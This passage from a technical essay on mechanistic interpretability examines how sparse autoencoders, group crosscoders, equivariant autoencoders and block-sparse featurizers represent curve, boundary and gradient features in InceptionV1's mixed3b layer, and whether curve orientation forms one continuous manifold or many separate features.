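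The existing autoencoders could also provide evidence of absorption, in which a general feature keeps its dictionary direction but its encoder gains negative weights that switch it off when a specific feature is present. If the encoder of the double curve feature shows this pattern and its dictionary direction does not, absorption becomes more likely. The feature could also be tested on photographs. It should be treated as a feature if it fires on a recognisable kind of shape that the single-curve features miss, but it is probably a remnant of an incomplete split if it fires only weakly and always alongside one of them.

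Training with a larger dictionary would be less useful, because the double curve feature could shrink whether it came from absorption or from a shortage of dictionary entries. A larger dictionary makes absorption worse and removes mixtures caused by the shortage.

### Brightness gradients and boundaries

Gorton gives two further examples of features that differ from the neurons they draw on. One is conv2d1/f/196, which responds to brightness gradients, or gradual changes from light to dark. The circuits group could not categorise the neuron most involved in this feature, conv2d1/n/44. Gorton's autoencoder splits the neuron into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor edges.

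This is the clearest of Gorton's examples of a feature with no dedicated neuron. Someone inspecting n/44 would see a confusing mixture and might well miss the gradient. The mixture may be less arbitrary than it looks, because an edge is also a change in brightness, only a sharper one. A neuron that responds to both edges and gradients could have a broad preference for changes in brightness. Its response to colour contrast is harder to explain this way.

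The feature mixed3b/f/95 responds to object boundaries in general. Its largest weight is on neuron 376, which responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to split 376 into this general boundary feature and another for fur boundaries at the same orientation. Anyone who studied the neuron would already have seen both its response to boundaries and its preference for fur, so the two features refine an existing neuron rather than reveal unsuspected stimuli.

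We suspect superposition in the double curve neurons because two curves at different orientations seldom occur together. That reason does not apply here, since every fur boundary is also a boundary. Absorption requires this kind of relation between a general feature and a specific one. A useful check would be whether f/95 still fires on fur boundaries. If it does not, it is a feature for boundaries without fur, and the split reflects the autoencoder's sparsity penalty more than a distinction in the network.

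The boundary feature may also be incomplete, because this autoencoder covered only the 5×5 branch and many features in mixed3b spread over several branches.

The single-curve features from neuron 359 are harder to classify because Gorton does not give their orientations. If they match the orientations of ordinary curve neurons, 359 only contributes to features that already had their own neurons. They may instead fall in the gaps between those orientations, as the circuits group's remark about double curve neurons suggests. In that case they are curve features with no dedicated neuron, and 359 is one of the neurons that encoded the missing orientations. Plotting the two curves on the same radial chart as the ten curve neurons would show which is true.

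## How curve features group by rotation and reflection

A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of directions but doesn't group them. The curve features count as a family only because researchers recognised each of them as a curve. The circuits group formed its families of neurons the same way in 2020, when it sorted the 1,056 neurons of early vision by hand. It studied some neurons for months and many others for a few minutes. The group called its families ad hoc, suspecting that some were real but regarding many as categories of convenience, and asked whether a better taxonomy exists.

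Sorting by hand is harder with autoencoders, because a dictionary for all of mixed3b with eight entries per neuron has 3,840 directions. Comparing the directions automatically by cosine similarity, the usual measure, does not help much. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. Any two different neurons are separate axes of activation space, so two curve neurons have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as a curve neuron and a colour neuron.

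Two curve neurons are related if rotating the image turns one neuron's preferred stimulus into the other's. Olah and colleagues could check a suspected family of these neurons by rotating images, but they first had to find it by going through the neurons, which they said took a lot of work. Gorton (2024) instead built the rotation into dictionary training in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*.

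### Thirty-two versions of one image

The method adapts the crosscoder, which *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the same month. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers together instead of one, so each feature has a single strength for a given input but a separate direction in each layer. Gorton used one layer, with transformed copies of the image in place of the different layers.

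The copies come from a mathematical group, a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another member and every member has an inverse. Gorton chose the dihedral group with 32 elements, which consists of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a reflection.

Let a(I) be the activation vector at one position when the network processes image I. The crosscoder's input and its target are

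x₀ = a(I)

x = [a(gI) for every g in the group]

In mixed3b, x₀ has 480 numbers and x has 32 blocks of 480, or 15,360 numbers. The encoder, the decoder and the loss are

f(x₀) = ReLU(W x₀ + c)

x̂ = D f(x₀) + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

with the loss averaged over all samples. The vector dᵢ is the column of D that belongs to feature i, and it has 32 blocks as well. The encoder receives only the activation for the untransformed image, but the decoder has to predict all 32. Each dᵢ therefore records how the layer's response changes as the feature's stimulus turns and flips. This design also lets Gorton make feature visualizations as cheaply as for an ordinary autoencoder, because the encoder doesn't need 32 versions of the image.

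Gorton's penalty differs slightly from the one Lindsey and colleagues used. They add up the lengths of a feature's blocks, while Gorton takes the length of the whole vector. For a feature with a length of 1 in all 32 blocks, the penalty per unit of strength is 32 under their rule and √32, or about 5.7, under Gorton's. For a feature confined to one block of length 1, it is 1 under both. Adding up the lengths helps find features specific to one layer. Gorton's version seems better for rotations, since a curve is still a curve after any rotation and should appear in every block.

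All 32 blocks must describe the same spot in the picture. Gorton draws a circular mask on the grid of positions, because a rotation moves the corners of a square image out of the frame. The procedure then picks ten positions per image inside the mask, favouring those with large activation vectors. After the network processes each transformed image, the procedure turns the resulting grid back and reads the vectors at the chosen positions. Turning the grid back moves the vectors to their original places but leaves the 480 numbers in each unchanged, so they still describe a rotated curve. The positions match exactly only for quarter turns.

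### A small example with four rotations

Suppose a layer has one neuron each for curves that face up, left, down and right, and each curve excites only its own neuron. The activation vectors for these curves are U, L, D and R. The layer also has neurons for horizontal lines (H), vertical lines (V) and circles (C). If we use anticlockwise quarter turns and no flips, the decoder vectors have four blocks.

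| Feature | No turn | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve facing up | U | L | D | R |
| Curve facing left | L | D | R | U |
| Horizontal line | H | V | H | V |
| Vertical line | V | H | V | H |
| Circle | C | C | C | C |

The two curve features have a cosine similarity of 0 when compared block by block. Moving every block of the upward curve one place to the left, and the first block to the end, gives exactly the vector of the leftward curve, so the similarity becomes 1. No shift makes a curve feature resemble a line feature.

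Gorton therefore scores two features by their best match over all the group's transformations:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

Here g rearranges the blocks of dⱼ without changing the numbers inside each block. A family is a set of features whose pairwise scores are high.

Sixteen rotations should be enough for curves. They are 22.5 degrees apart, so the best rotation leaves two features at most 11.25 degrees out of alignment. If many neurons with Gaussian tuning curves 30 degrees wide covered the circle evenly, the features' similarity at that mismatch would still be about 0.97. With only four rotations, the worst mismatch would be 45 degrees and the similarity would fall to 0.57.

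When an image turns anticlockwise, its flipped versions turn clockwise. Flipping a feature should therefore swap the two halves of its vector and reverse the order of the blocks within each half, except for the first block, which stays first. Gorton's paper describes a rule that reverses only one half. That can't be right as written, because flipping twice should restore the original vector, and under this rule it doesn't. In the four-rotation example with flips added, the rule gives a leftward curve and its mirror image a score of 0.75 instead of 1.

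This hardly matters for curves, because the mirror image of an arc is also a rotated arc, and a plain shift can match the two. It could matter for S-shaped curves, which Olah and colleagues found in mirror-image pairs that can't be rotated into each other. The mistake may be in the description and not the code.

### Curves repeat after a full turn, lines after half

The decoder vectors also show the symmetry of a single feature. Gorton splits a feature's vector into its 32 blocks and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair. If two blocks are alike, the layer responds similarly to the two transformed versions of the stimulus.

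The paper shows results for three features of decreasing curvature. The blocks of the curve features match again only after a full 360-degree turn, while those of a line feature, number 295, also match after 180 degrees, or eight rotation steps. Olah and colleagues had noted the same difference between families of neurons and had found neurons for hatched textures that repeat after 90 degrees.

The table gives the number of different blocks expected among the 32 for an ideal shape lined up with one of the group's mirror axes. An S-curve has no mirror axis, so its count is the same at any angle.

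| Shape | Repeats after | Is its mirror image a rotated copy? | Different blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | 360° | yes | 16 |
| S-curve | 180° | no | 16 |
| Straight line | 180° | yes | 8 |
| Square hatching | 90° | yes | 4 |
| Circle | any turn | yes | 1 |

The line result would hold for almost any network, because a straight line turned by 180 degrees is the same picture, apart from any difference between its two sides. The curve result is more informative about InceptionV1. A layer that registered only the direction of the curve's tangent would respond alike to an arc and its half-turned copy, as the early curve neurons do to some extent, but mixed3b responds differently to the two. This agrees with the clean single petals of the ten curve neurons, and the result also covers the rest of the layer.

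### Do the families separate by themselves?

To look for families, Gorton calculated the score for every pair of features and plotted the result with UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The features formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the families the circuits group had made by hand. One cluster, of divots and corners, was arranged as a spectrum from angular shapes to curved ones. (A divot is a sharp curve that sticks out.)

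For comparison, Gorton plotted features from a standard autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b. Its curve features showed some structure, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

However, the comparison changes both the autoencoder and the similarity measure. The plot for the standard autoencoder used plain cosine similarity, which does not account for rotation. In the four-rotation example, plain similarity puts the upward curve as far from the leftward curve as from a circle. The clearer clusters may come mostly from the best-match score, and a standard autoencoder might produce equally clear clusters if its features could be compared with that score.

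An appendix to the paper describes how to do this. Before crosscoders existed, Gorton recorded how strongly each feature of an ordinary autoencoder fired on all 32 versions of many images, then looked for the reordering of versions that best matched one feature's record to another's. Gorton gives no results and explains that the records become unwieldy. With one position from each of 10,000 images, a record has 320,000 numbers, about 20 times as many as a decoder vector in the group crosscoder. That size is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive, and using this method would show whether the crosscoder itself improves the grouping.

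The group crosscoder also trained for only one pass over its data, while Gorton's earlier autoencoders trained for about 500. Shorter training should hurt the crosscoder, so it doesn't explain why the crosscoder's clusters look clearer, but it does make the individual features less trustworthy. Gorton doesn't report the crosscoder's dictionary size or reconstruction error.

Readers also have to judge the clusters by eye, but UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the distances between clusters mean little. A simple check would be to count how often a feature's best match comes from the same hand-made family, using the scores rather than the plot. But some agreement would be guaranteed, because the circuits group looked for rotated copies when it made many of its families.

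A high score is also possible when the network handles the two orientations differently. Suppose the layer in the example represented leftward curves with a mixture of three neurons, and every other curve with one. The block L would look different from the rest, but it would appear in the right place in both curve features' vectors, so the shift would still match them perfectly. The score shows that the features' stimuli are rotated copies of each other. The evidence that the network also builds the features with rotated copies of one circuit comes from the weights.

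The crosscoder therefore only partly resolves whether the families are real. Curves that differ only in orientation are now grouped by an explicit rule instead of a researcher's judgement, but the rule depends on which group of transformations is chosen. Rotations and flips do not turn a small curve into a large one, or a green and purple boundary into a blue and yellow one. Gorton suggests adding changes of scale or hue. These can interact with rotation, as Olah and colleagues point out for neurons that respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two sides, which has the same effect as rotating the image by 180 degrees.

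### Learning the rotation as a matrix

A group crosscoder stores a separate set of 32 blocks for every feature. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) object that its dictionary grows with the size of the group and that its encoder trains only on untransformed images. The training limitation matters less for curves than for most features, because upright photographs contain curves at many angles but few upside-down faces, for example.

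Their alternative, the equivariant sparse autoencoder, separates what a picture contains from how it has turned. Let ψ(x) be the activation vector for an upright image x, and let g be a rotation by one step. An autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D learns to return the upright activation whichever version it receives, and a matrix M learns to turn that activation back:

D(E(ψ(gᵖx))) ≈ ψ(x)

Mᵖ ψ(x) ≈ ψ(gᵖx)

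Here p is the number of steps. In the four-rotation example, M would map U to L, L to D, D to R and R back to U, so one dictionary entry for an upward curve could represent all four orientations. For mixed3b, M would have 480 × 480 = 230,400 numbers, regardless of the number of rotations. The decoder vectors of 15 features in Gorton's crosscoder contain the same number.

Erdogan and Lucic tested how well such a matrix predicts the activations for rotated images in five networks. They compared its predictions with those from setting M to the identity matrix, which assumes that rotation doesn't change the activations. The scores below give the share of the variance in the activations that each prediction explains for quarter turns. The last column is calculated from the other two.

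| Network | Images | No change assumed | Learned matrix | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional autoencoder | drawn shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Small fully connected autoencoder | drawn shapes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Pretrained vision transformer | drawn shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Pretrained galaxy model | galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 | 37% |
| Pretrained blood cell model | blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |

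The matrix works almost perfectly in the two small networks, which Erdogan and Lucic trained themselves on rotated images of simple shapes. The high scores for the pretrained models are less impressive, because those models' activations changed little under rotation. In the galaxy model, the matrix leaves more than half of the change in activations unexplained.

The features were still more useful for some purposes. Erdogan and Lucic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect properties of the drawn shapes from reconstructions that used only a few features. With eight features, and with flips included, probes for a shape's orientation reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.82, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. On the galaxy and blood cell images, probes also performed better with the equivariant autoencoders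 than with ordinary ones, although the equivariant autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Erdogan and Lucic tested up to 32 versions of each feature on artificial data, but only quarter turns and flips on trained networks, which did not include InceptionV1. Such a matrix would still be a stricter test of mixed3b than the group crosscoder, which can give each feature its own pattern of change. A single matrix has to map every curve feature to the next orientation, including features whose orientations fall between those of the neurons, and do the same for lines and boundaries. If one matrix for a 22.5-degree turn predicted the layer's activations well, and much better than assuming no change, that would be direct evidence that the whole layer follows a consistent rule when the image rotates.

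## Whether the curve features are pieces of one continuous structure

As a drawn arc rotates through 360 degrees, the activation vector in mixed3b traces a closed loop, a simple example of a manifold. Each curve neuron's activation falls as the next one's rises. People can agree on this and still disagree about how many curve features the loop contains.

The layer may have many curve features, each with its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* treats the neurons this way, and under this view the features Gorton used to fill the gaps between orientations are simply more of the same kind. Alternatively, the layer may have a single curve feature with several dimensions. In those dimensions, a vector's distance from zero would give the strength of the curve, and its position around a loop would give the orientation. The neurons and the autoencoder features would then be samples of this one feature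 at different orientations.

### A feature made of rays

Chris Olah of the circuits group described such features in a note Anthropic published in July 2024. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), in which Joshua Engels and colleagues argued that some language model features have more than one dimension. In one of their examples, a model places the days of the week around a circle.

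*Toy Models of Superposition* defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. Olah later separated two ideas in that definition. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction when the feature gets stronger. Olah considers the second idea much more important, because researchers could adapt most of their methods to multidimensional features but would have to start again if features did not add and scale.

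This second idea limits the shape a curve feature can have. The activation vector should move straight outwards along a ray if a curve at 30 degrees becomes bolder, and sideways to a neighbouring ray if the curve turns. Each ray is an ordinary direction with a fixed meaning, such as "curve at 30 degrees", so a search for single directions will find curve directions even if the network has only one curve feature. In the continuous case, however, there are infinitely many rays, and nothing in the network distinguishes any ten or twenty of them from the rest.

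Olah suggests continuity as a sign that a feature has several dimensions. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents time of the week continuously. This test is weak for curves because every step in InceptionV1 is a continuous function of its input, so smoothly rotating a drawn curve produces a continuous path of activations whatever the network represents. The names of days are discrete, so a point between two of them is more informative.

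Another question in the note is whether a manifold has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that is an especially natural way to describe it. The curve neurons give some support to the idea of separate features, because the ReLU distinguishes their directions from others and only some orientations have their own neuron. But any network that represents a loop with neurons has to give each neuron some preferred orientation, so the ten orientations may be special to the network or may be an accident of training.

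### Why an autoencoder divides a circle

The number of features an autoencoder finds on a loop depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath studied this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, using toy data that contained no separate features. They worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers also led the two main studies of 2026 on this question, so the three papers are not independent.

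Take points on a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Suppose that an autoencoder has n evenly spaced directions and reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The total strength it needs, averaged over the circle, is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

which comes to 1.27 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The L1 penalty is λ times this total, so more directions always lower the penalty, but by less and less. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with these three dictionary sizes, among others, and the larger ones did divide the circle into shorter arcs. Covering a manifold in this way with features that each respond to only a part of it is called tiling.

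When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two dictionary entries per dimension, or four in a plane. Michaud and colleagues think these autoencoders learned one direction for each side of each axis.

The encoder's threshold can explain the difference. If the encoder subtracts 0.87 before the ReLU, a feature responds to a 60-degree arc of the unit circle. At a radius of 2 it responds to a 129-degree arc, and at a radius of 0.5 it never responds. Without a threshold, a feature in a plane is active over half the circle. If an autoencoder with such features reconstructs every point exactly, its sparsity penalty (the sum of the activations) averages at least 1.27 times the radius. Four features are enough to reach that minimum, and adding more doesn't lower it.

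Curves in photographs vary in contrast, so the points at varying distances seem to model them better. But the loop in mixed3b does not lie in a plane, and with more dimensions, negative weights on the outer neighbours can keep a feature narrow at any contrast, as they do for the feature between two neurons. Michaud and colleagues were unsure what happens when a manifold with few dimensions "ripples" through many others, as the curve loop does.

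Their main concern was the effect of tiling on the rest of the dictionary. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n dictionary entries bring the loss on a feature down to a level proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the autoencoder discovers grows in proportion to its dictionary. If β is smaller, a dictionary with N entries discovers a number of features proportional only to

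N^((1+β)/(1+α))

because most of the new entries go to manifolds that it has already found. In a simulation with one slowly improving manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million entries discovered only 3 million features. Curves are common in photographs, so a large dictionary could spend many entries on them. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, and consider the early plateau probably the strongest argument that they do not.

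In an appendix, they looked for signs of tiling in InceptionV1. They trained an L1 autoencoder on mixed3b with 7,680 entries, or 16 per neuron. If many entries tile one manifold, neighbouring directions should be almost parallel. A meaningful fraction of the entries did have a very high cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour. They warn that these entries may be duplicates, since the L1 penalty does little to prevent an autoencoder from learning the same feature twice.

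The analysis does not identify which of these near-parallel entries, if any, respond to curves. By a rough calculation, if many neurons with Gaussian tuning curves 30 degrees wide covered the circle evenly, 20 curve features spread around it would have a similarity of about 0.91 with their neighbours. A similarity of 0.99 would require about 60 curve features. Measuring the entries' responses to drawn curves would show whether they are duplicates, which would peak at the same orientation, or tiles, which would peak at slightly different ones.

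### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three regimes in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, one small group of features is enough to reconstruct every point, and their relative strengths encode the point's position on the manifold. In shattering, each feature covers its own region, and features for different regions rarely fire together. In dilution, many overlapping features fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Of the three, only shattering and dilution are forms of tiling.

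To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained Top-k autoencoders with 512 entries on sums of these shapes. Compact capture was best when the autoencoder could use about four features at a time. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The same data can therefore produce different sets of features, depending on how many the researcher lets the autoencoder use at a time.

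Bhalla and colleagues then turned to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model in which they had found smooth shapes for concepts such as temperature, age and colour. These shapes affect the model's output, since its predictions changed smoothly as they moved an activation from the average position for one day of the week to that for the next. They trained five types of autoencoder on the model. The autoencoders diluted all the concepts, on average using far more features to reconstruct each one than it had dimensions.

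The individual directions that different autoencoders learned matched only weakly, but on a given manifold their features together traced very similar geometry. If curve orientation is one continuous feature, autoencoders trained separately on mixed3b should likewise recover the same loop, even if their individual features fall at different orientations along it.

Gorton's curve features tile the loop, since each responds to a narrow range of orientations. Whether they shatter or dilute it depends on how many of them fire on a single curve, which Gorton does not report. A method from Bhalla and colleagues could help distinguish the two cases. They fit a statistical model to which features fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. Features that shatter a manifold strongly exclude one another, while those that dilute it show a mixture of attraction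 and exclusion. In Llama, this method grouped features by concept much better than cosine similarity did.

### Blocks instead of single directions

If tiling comes from describing a curved shape with single directions, a method with larger units might avoid it. Fel and colleagues developed such a method, the block-sparse featurizer, and published it in June 2026. Its dictionary consists of blocks, each with b directions that span a small subspace. The featurizer rewrites an activation vector as

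x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates. The ideal objective is to minimise

½ ‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ · (number of blocks with nonzero z_g)

The penalty grows with the number of active blocks, but not with the number of coordinates used within each block. An activation vector can therefore contain only a few features, but each of them can vary freely in b dimensions. Fel and colleagues derive this objective by assuming that an activation is a sum of a few active blocks plus random noise, and that a block's coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere within a fixed radius. Under these assumptions, minimising the objective gives the most probable coordinates.

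A two-dimensional block in a block-sparse featurizer can represent a curve of strength s and orientation θ as the vector (s cos θ, s sin θ), which has length s and angle θ. At a fixed strength, these vectors form a loop as the orientation changes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot represent the loop this way with two features because its ReLU prevents negative activations, so it needs separate features for opposite sides of the loop. Block-sparse featurizers allow negative coordinates because they don't apply a ReLU to each one.

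The length of z_g also determines whether a block is active. Selection uses only the length because the axes within a block are arbitrary, and rotating them changes the coordinates of z_g but not its length or the reconstruction. Finding the best combination of blocks exactly is computationally infeasible in general. For curves, Fel and colleagues used a version called the Grassmannian featurizer, in which the directions within each block are at right angles to one another. It approximates the best combination by taking the dot products of x with each block's directions, multiplying them by one learned constant, and keeping the k blocks with the longest resulting vectors.

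Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method on artificial data. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, half straight segments and half curved, and added four together for each sample. For each shape, they measured how much of its variance the best-matching block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A least-squares reconstruction given the true subspaces scored 0.99, and a Top-k autoencoder scored 0.53.

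The test favours blocks in two ways. The data follow exactly the model the method assumes, and the scoring counted only as many autoencoder features as the shape's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle. An autoencoder that divides a circle among ten features will score badly when only two of them count, even if the ten together reconstruct it well. The low score shows that a few autoencoder features represent a curved shape poorly, but it does not show that the autoencoder lost the information.

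### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV1, a real network whose curve neurons were already well known. They trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16 dimensions per block and ran the network on drawn curves at 1,800 orientations. One block was active at all of them, but no single neuron or Top-k feature was. The paper places the curve neurons in the network's "early layers" but doesn't name the layer used to train the featurizer, so it is unclear whether these results describe mixed3b.

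The continuous reading predicts a block that covers the whole circle, but separate curve features could also produce one. A 16-dimensional block has room for the axes of all ten curve neurons in mixed3b, and such a block would respond whenever any of the ten did. The penalty also encourages the featurizer to put neurons that fire together into the same block. Each curve neuron overlaps with its neighbours, and these overlaps form a chain most of the way round the circle.

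The internal structure of the block is more informative. Any response that repeats after a full turn is a sum of waves called Fourier modes. Mode 1 repeats every 360 degrees, mode 2 every 180 and mode 3 every 120. Fel and colleagues found 59% of the block's variance in mode 1, 18% in mode 2 and 12% in mode 3, whereas a plain circle would have all of it in mode 1. Each mode occupies its own plane, in which the response goes round once, twice or three times as the curve makes a full turn.

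In an accompanying article, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call these modes symmetries that the model has learned. But Fourier modes can describe any periodic response, including noise, so they checked that the higher modes were not an artifact of the method. They kept the mode 1 part of the activations, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total power, and passed the result through the same block. Modes 2 and 3 then each contained only about 0.04% of the variance. Their shares with the original activations were more than 300 times as large.

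The block cannot have created the higher modes either. Because it is active at every orientation, its coordinates are a fixed linear function of the activations, so a pure mode 1 input gives a pure mode 1 output. A check confirmed this. The higher modes are also stronger in the activations than in the block. They therefore come from how the network responds to curves.

### What the Fourier modes can show

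The test with noise rules out one explanation of the higher modes, but it does not include separate curve neurons as an alternative. Their modes are easy to calculate. Suppose that every neuron has the same symmetrical tuning curve r around its own preferred orientation θⱼ, so that its response to a curve at orientation θ is r(θ − θⱼ). Written as a sum of waves, the tuning curve is

r(φ) = c₀ + 2c₁ cos φ + 2c₂ cos 2φ + 2c₃ cos 3φ + …

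A different preferred orientation shifts these waves without changing their heights, so each neuron has a variance of 2cₖ² in mode k. Adding up any number of neurons multiplies all the modes by the same amount, which leaves their shares unchanged:

share of mode k = cₖ² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …)

The shares depend only on the shape of the tuning curve, whether or not the neurons are evenly spaced. If they are evenly spaced and there are enough of them, the path in each plane goes around a circle k times, so that winding is not evidence of a single feature either.

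For a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ radians, cₖ² is proportional to exp(−k²σ²), so a narrower curve has more of its variance in the higher modes. The table compares the values for two Gaussian widths with the measurements of Fel and colleagues.

| Response | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, activations | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Measured, curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
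| Mode 1 plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate neurons, 30-degree Gaussian tuning | 63.7% | 28.0% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Separate neurons, 20-degree Gaussian tuning | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

A set of separate neurons therefore produces strong second and third modes without any underlying continuous feature. With a tuning width of 20 degrees, the calculation comes within about four percentage points of all four shares in the activations. This match is not evidence that the neurons have this tuning, because the width was chosen to fit and real tuning curves are neither identical nor exactly Gaussian. But the modes do look much as they would if the layer contained only ordinary tuned neurons.

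A single continuous feature could have the same modes, with the higher ones helping later layers distinguish curves of similar orientation. Olah's note points out that nearby points on a manifold are almost parallel, although the network may need to tell them apart. The network may therefore bend the manifold through more dimensions than its basic shape requires. On a plain circle, the responses to two curves 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87. With the four shares measured in the curve block, the similarity falls to about 0.57, measured from the average response.

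Both readings therefore predict higher modes, and the measured shares do not support one over the other. This is because a row of neurons with overlapping tuning curves traces a continuous loop as the stimulus rotates, so the loop and the row of neurons are two descriptions of the same activation vectors.

According to Fel and colleagues, the curve neurons whose responses repeat after 180 degrees read from mode 2. But any tuning curve that repeats after 180 degrees contains only even modes, so the repetition alone doesn't show where the neurons get their input. If the neurons belong to the layer under study, they also help create mode 2 there. The explanation needs evidence that such a neuron's incoming weights pick out the mode 2 plane of the previous layer. Without it, small receptive fields are a simpler explanation of why the early neurons respond again at 180 degrees.

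### The argument from compactness

Even if both descriptions fit, there may be reason to prefer the shorter one. Fel and colleagues compare block-sparse featurizers with ordinary autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to encode which features are active, their values, the reconstruction error, and a share of the dictionary.

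Blocks save the most bits in specifying which directions are active. Picking one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder that has to pick the same three individually out of 3,000 needs about 32 bits. Larger blocks also reconstruct more, but they have more coordinates to transmit, so the total number of bits is lowest at some intermediate block size.

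The measurements come from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on its final layer. When they allowed an error of 20% of the variance, which hardly affects classification, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size they tried. Two to four dimensions per block worked best. For the version with a separate encoder and decoder, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well as blocks. Fel and colleagues say that the differences near the best size are small and that readers should trust the direction of the effect more than the exact number.

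They also measured how many dimensions the blocks in DINOv3 effectively use. Their measure, the stable rank, is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It averaged between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. The InceptionV1 curve block has a stable rank of about 3.4, also in this range, if each of its modes splits its variance equally between the two dimensions of its plane. Ten separate neurons with 30-degree Gaussian tuning would have a stable rank of about 3.1, so this measure does not distinguish one continuous structure from separate features either.

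Fel and colleagues report no description lengths for InceptionV1, and the result from DINOv3 may not carry over. To describe one drawn curve, the featurizer transmits the index of a single block and up to 16 coordinates. An autoencoder that uses two or three neighbouring features transmits an index and a strength for each. The block's description could still be shorter, since its weaker coordinates need few bits and it may reconstruct the curve more accurately. Training both methods on mixed3b and comparing their description lengths on patches that contain curves would show which is shorter.

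### The neurons divide the loop too

Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features in an autoencoder is an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. This is a strong claim, but it is plausible as an account of the autoencoder's features, since a tight limit on active features and the L1 penalty can both make an autoencoder more likely to cover one continuous structure with many features.

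The paper also applies this explanation to the curve neurons, where it is weaker. InceptionV1 itself divides the loop among neurons that each respond to a limited range of orientations, even though it was trained to classify photographs, not to reconstruct activations from a few directions.

There are other possible reasons why the curve neurons have narrow, overlapping responses. A neuron's output cannot be negative after the ReLU, so one neuron cannot represent a full wave around the circle. Four very broadly tuned neurons could together represent a plain circle, but nearby orientations would be hard to distinguish. Fel and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 proof that narrow, overlapping responses are the best way for a certain type of network to preserve similarities between its inputs. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex divide up the orientations of edges, and place cells in the hippocampus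 divide up the space around an animal. Neuroscientists have long read continuous quantities from the joint activity of such cells, while also studying each cell's own preference.

In a close parallel, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a language model keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text, and describes the representation both as a family of discrete features and as a one-dimensional manifold. The best description of the curves in InceptionV1 may also depend on the purpose. The loop is better for predicting how the layer responds to a new orientation, while the neurons are the units that the weights connect.

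Those weights could still provide evidence for separate features. For any neuron in mixed4a, researchers could order its weights on the curve neurons by preferred orientation, at each position in the grid. If curve neurons with neighbouring orientations often had very different weights, later layers would be using them as distinct units. Smoothly changing weights would be consistent with both separate features and one continuous structure, but they would mean that the boundaries between curve neurons make little difference to what mixed4a computes.

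## What the curve features show about superposition

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Whether the curve loop is one feature or many therefore also affects what it can show about superposition. Superposition is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that a feature can be spread over several neurons and that a neuron can take part in several features.

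An example with two neurons shows how the claims differ. If the neurons represent a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), the feature is spread over both neurons, but neither helps represent anything else. If a second feature is added at right angles to the first, (0.71, −0.71), each neuron helps represent two features, but the features don't interfere, as in the rotated arrows of Shi and colleagues. The pair would have more features than dimensions only if a third feature were added.

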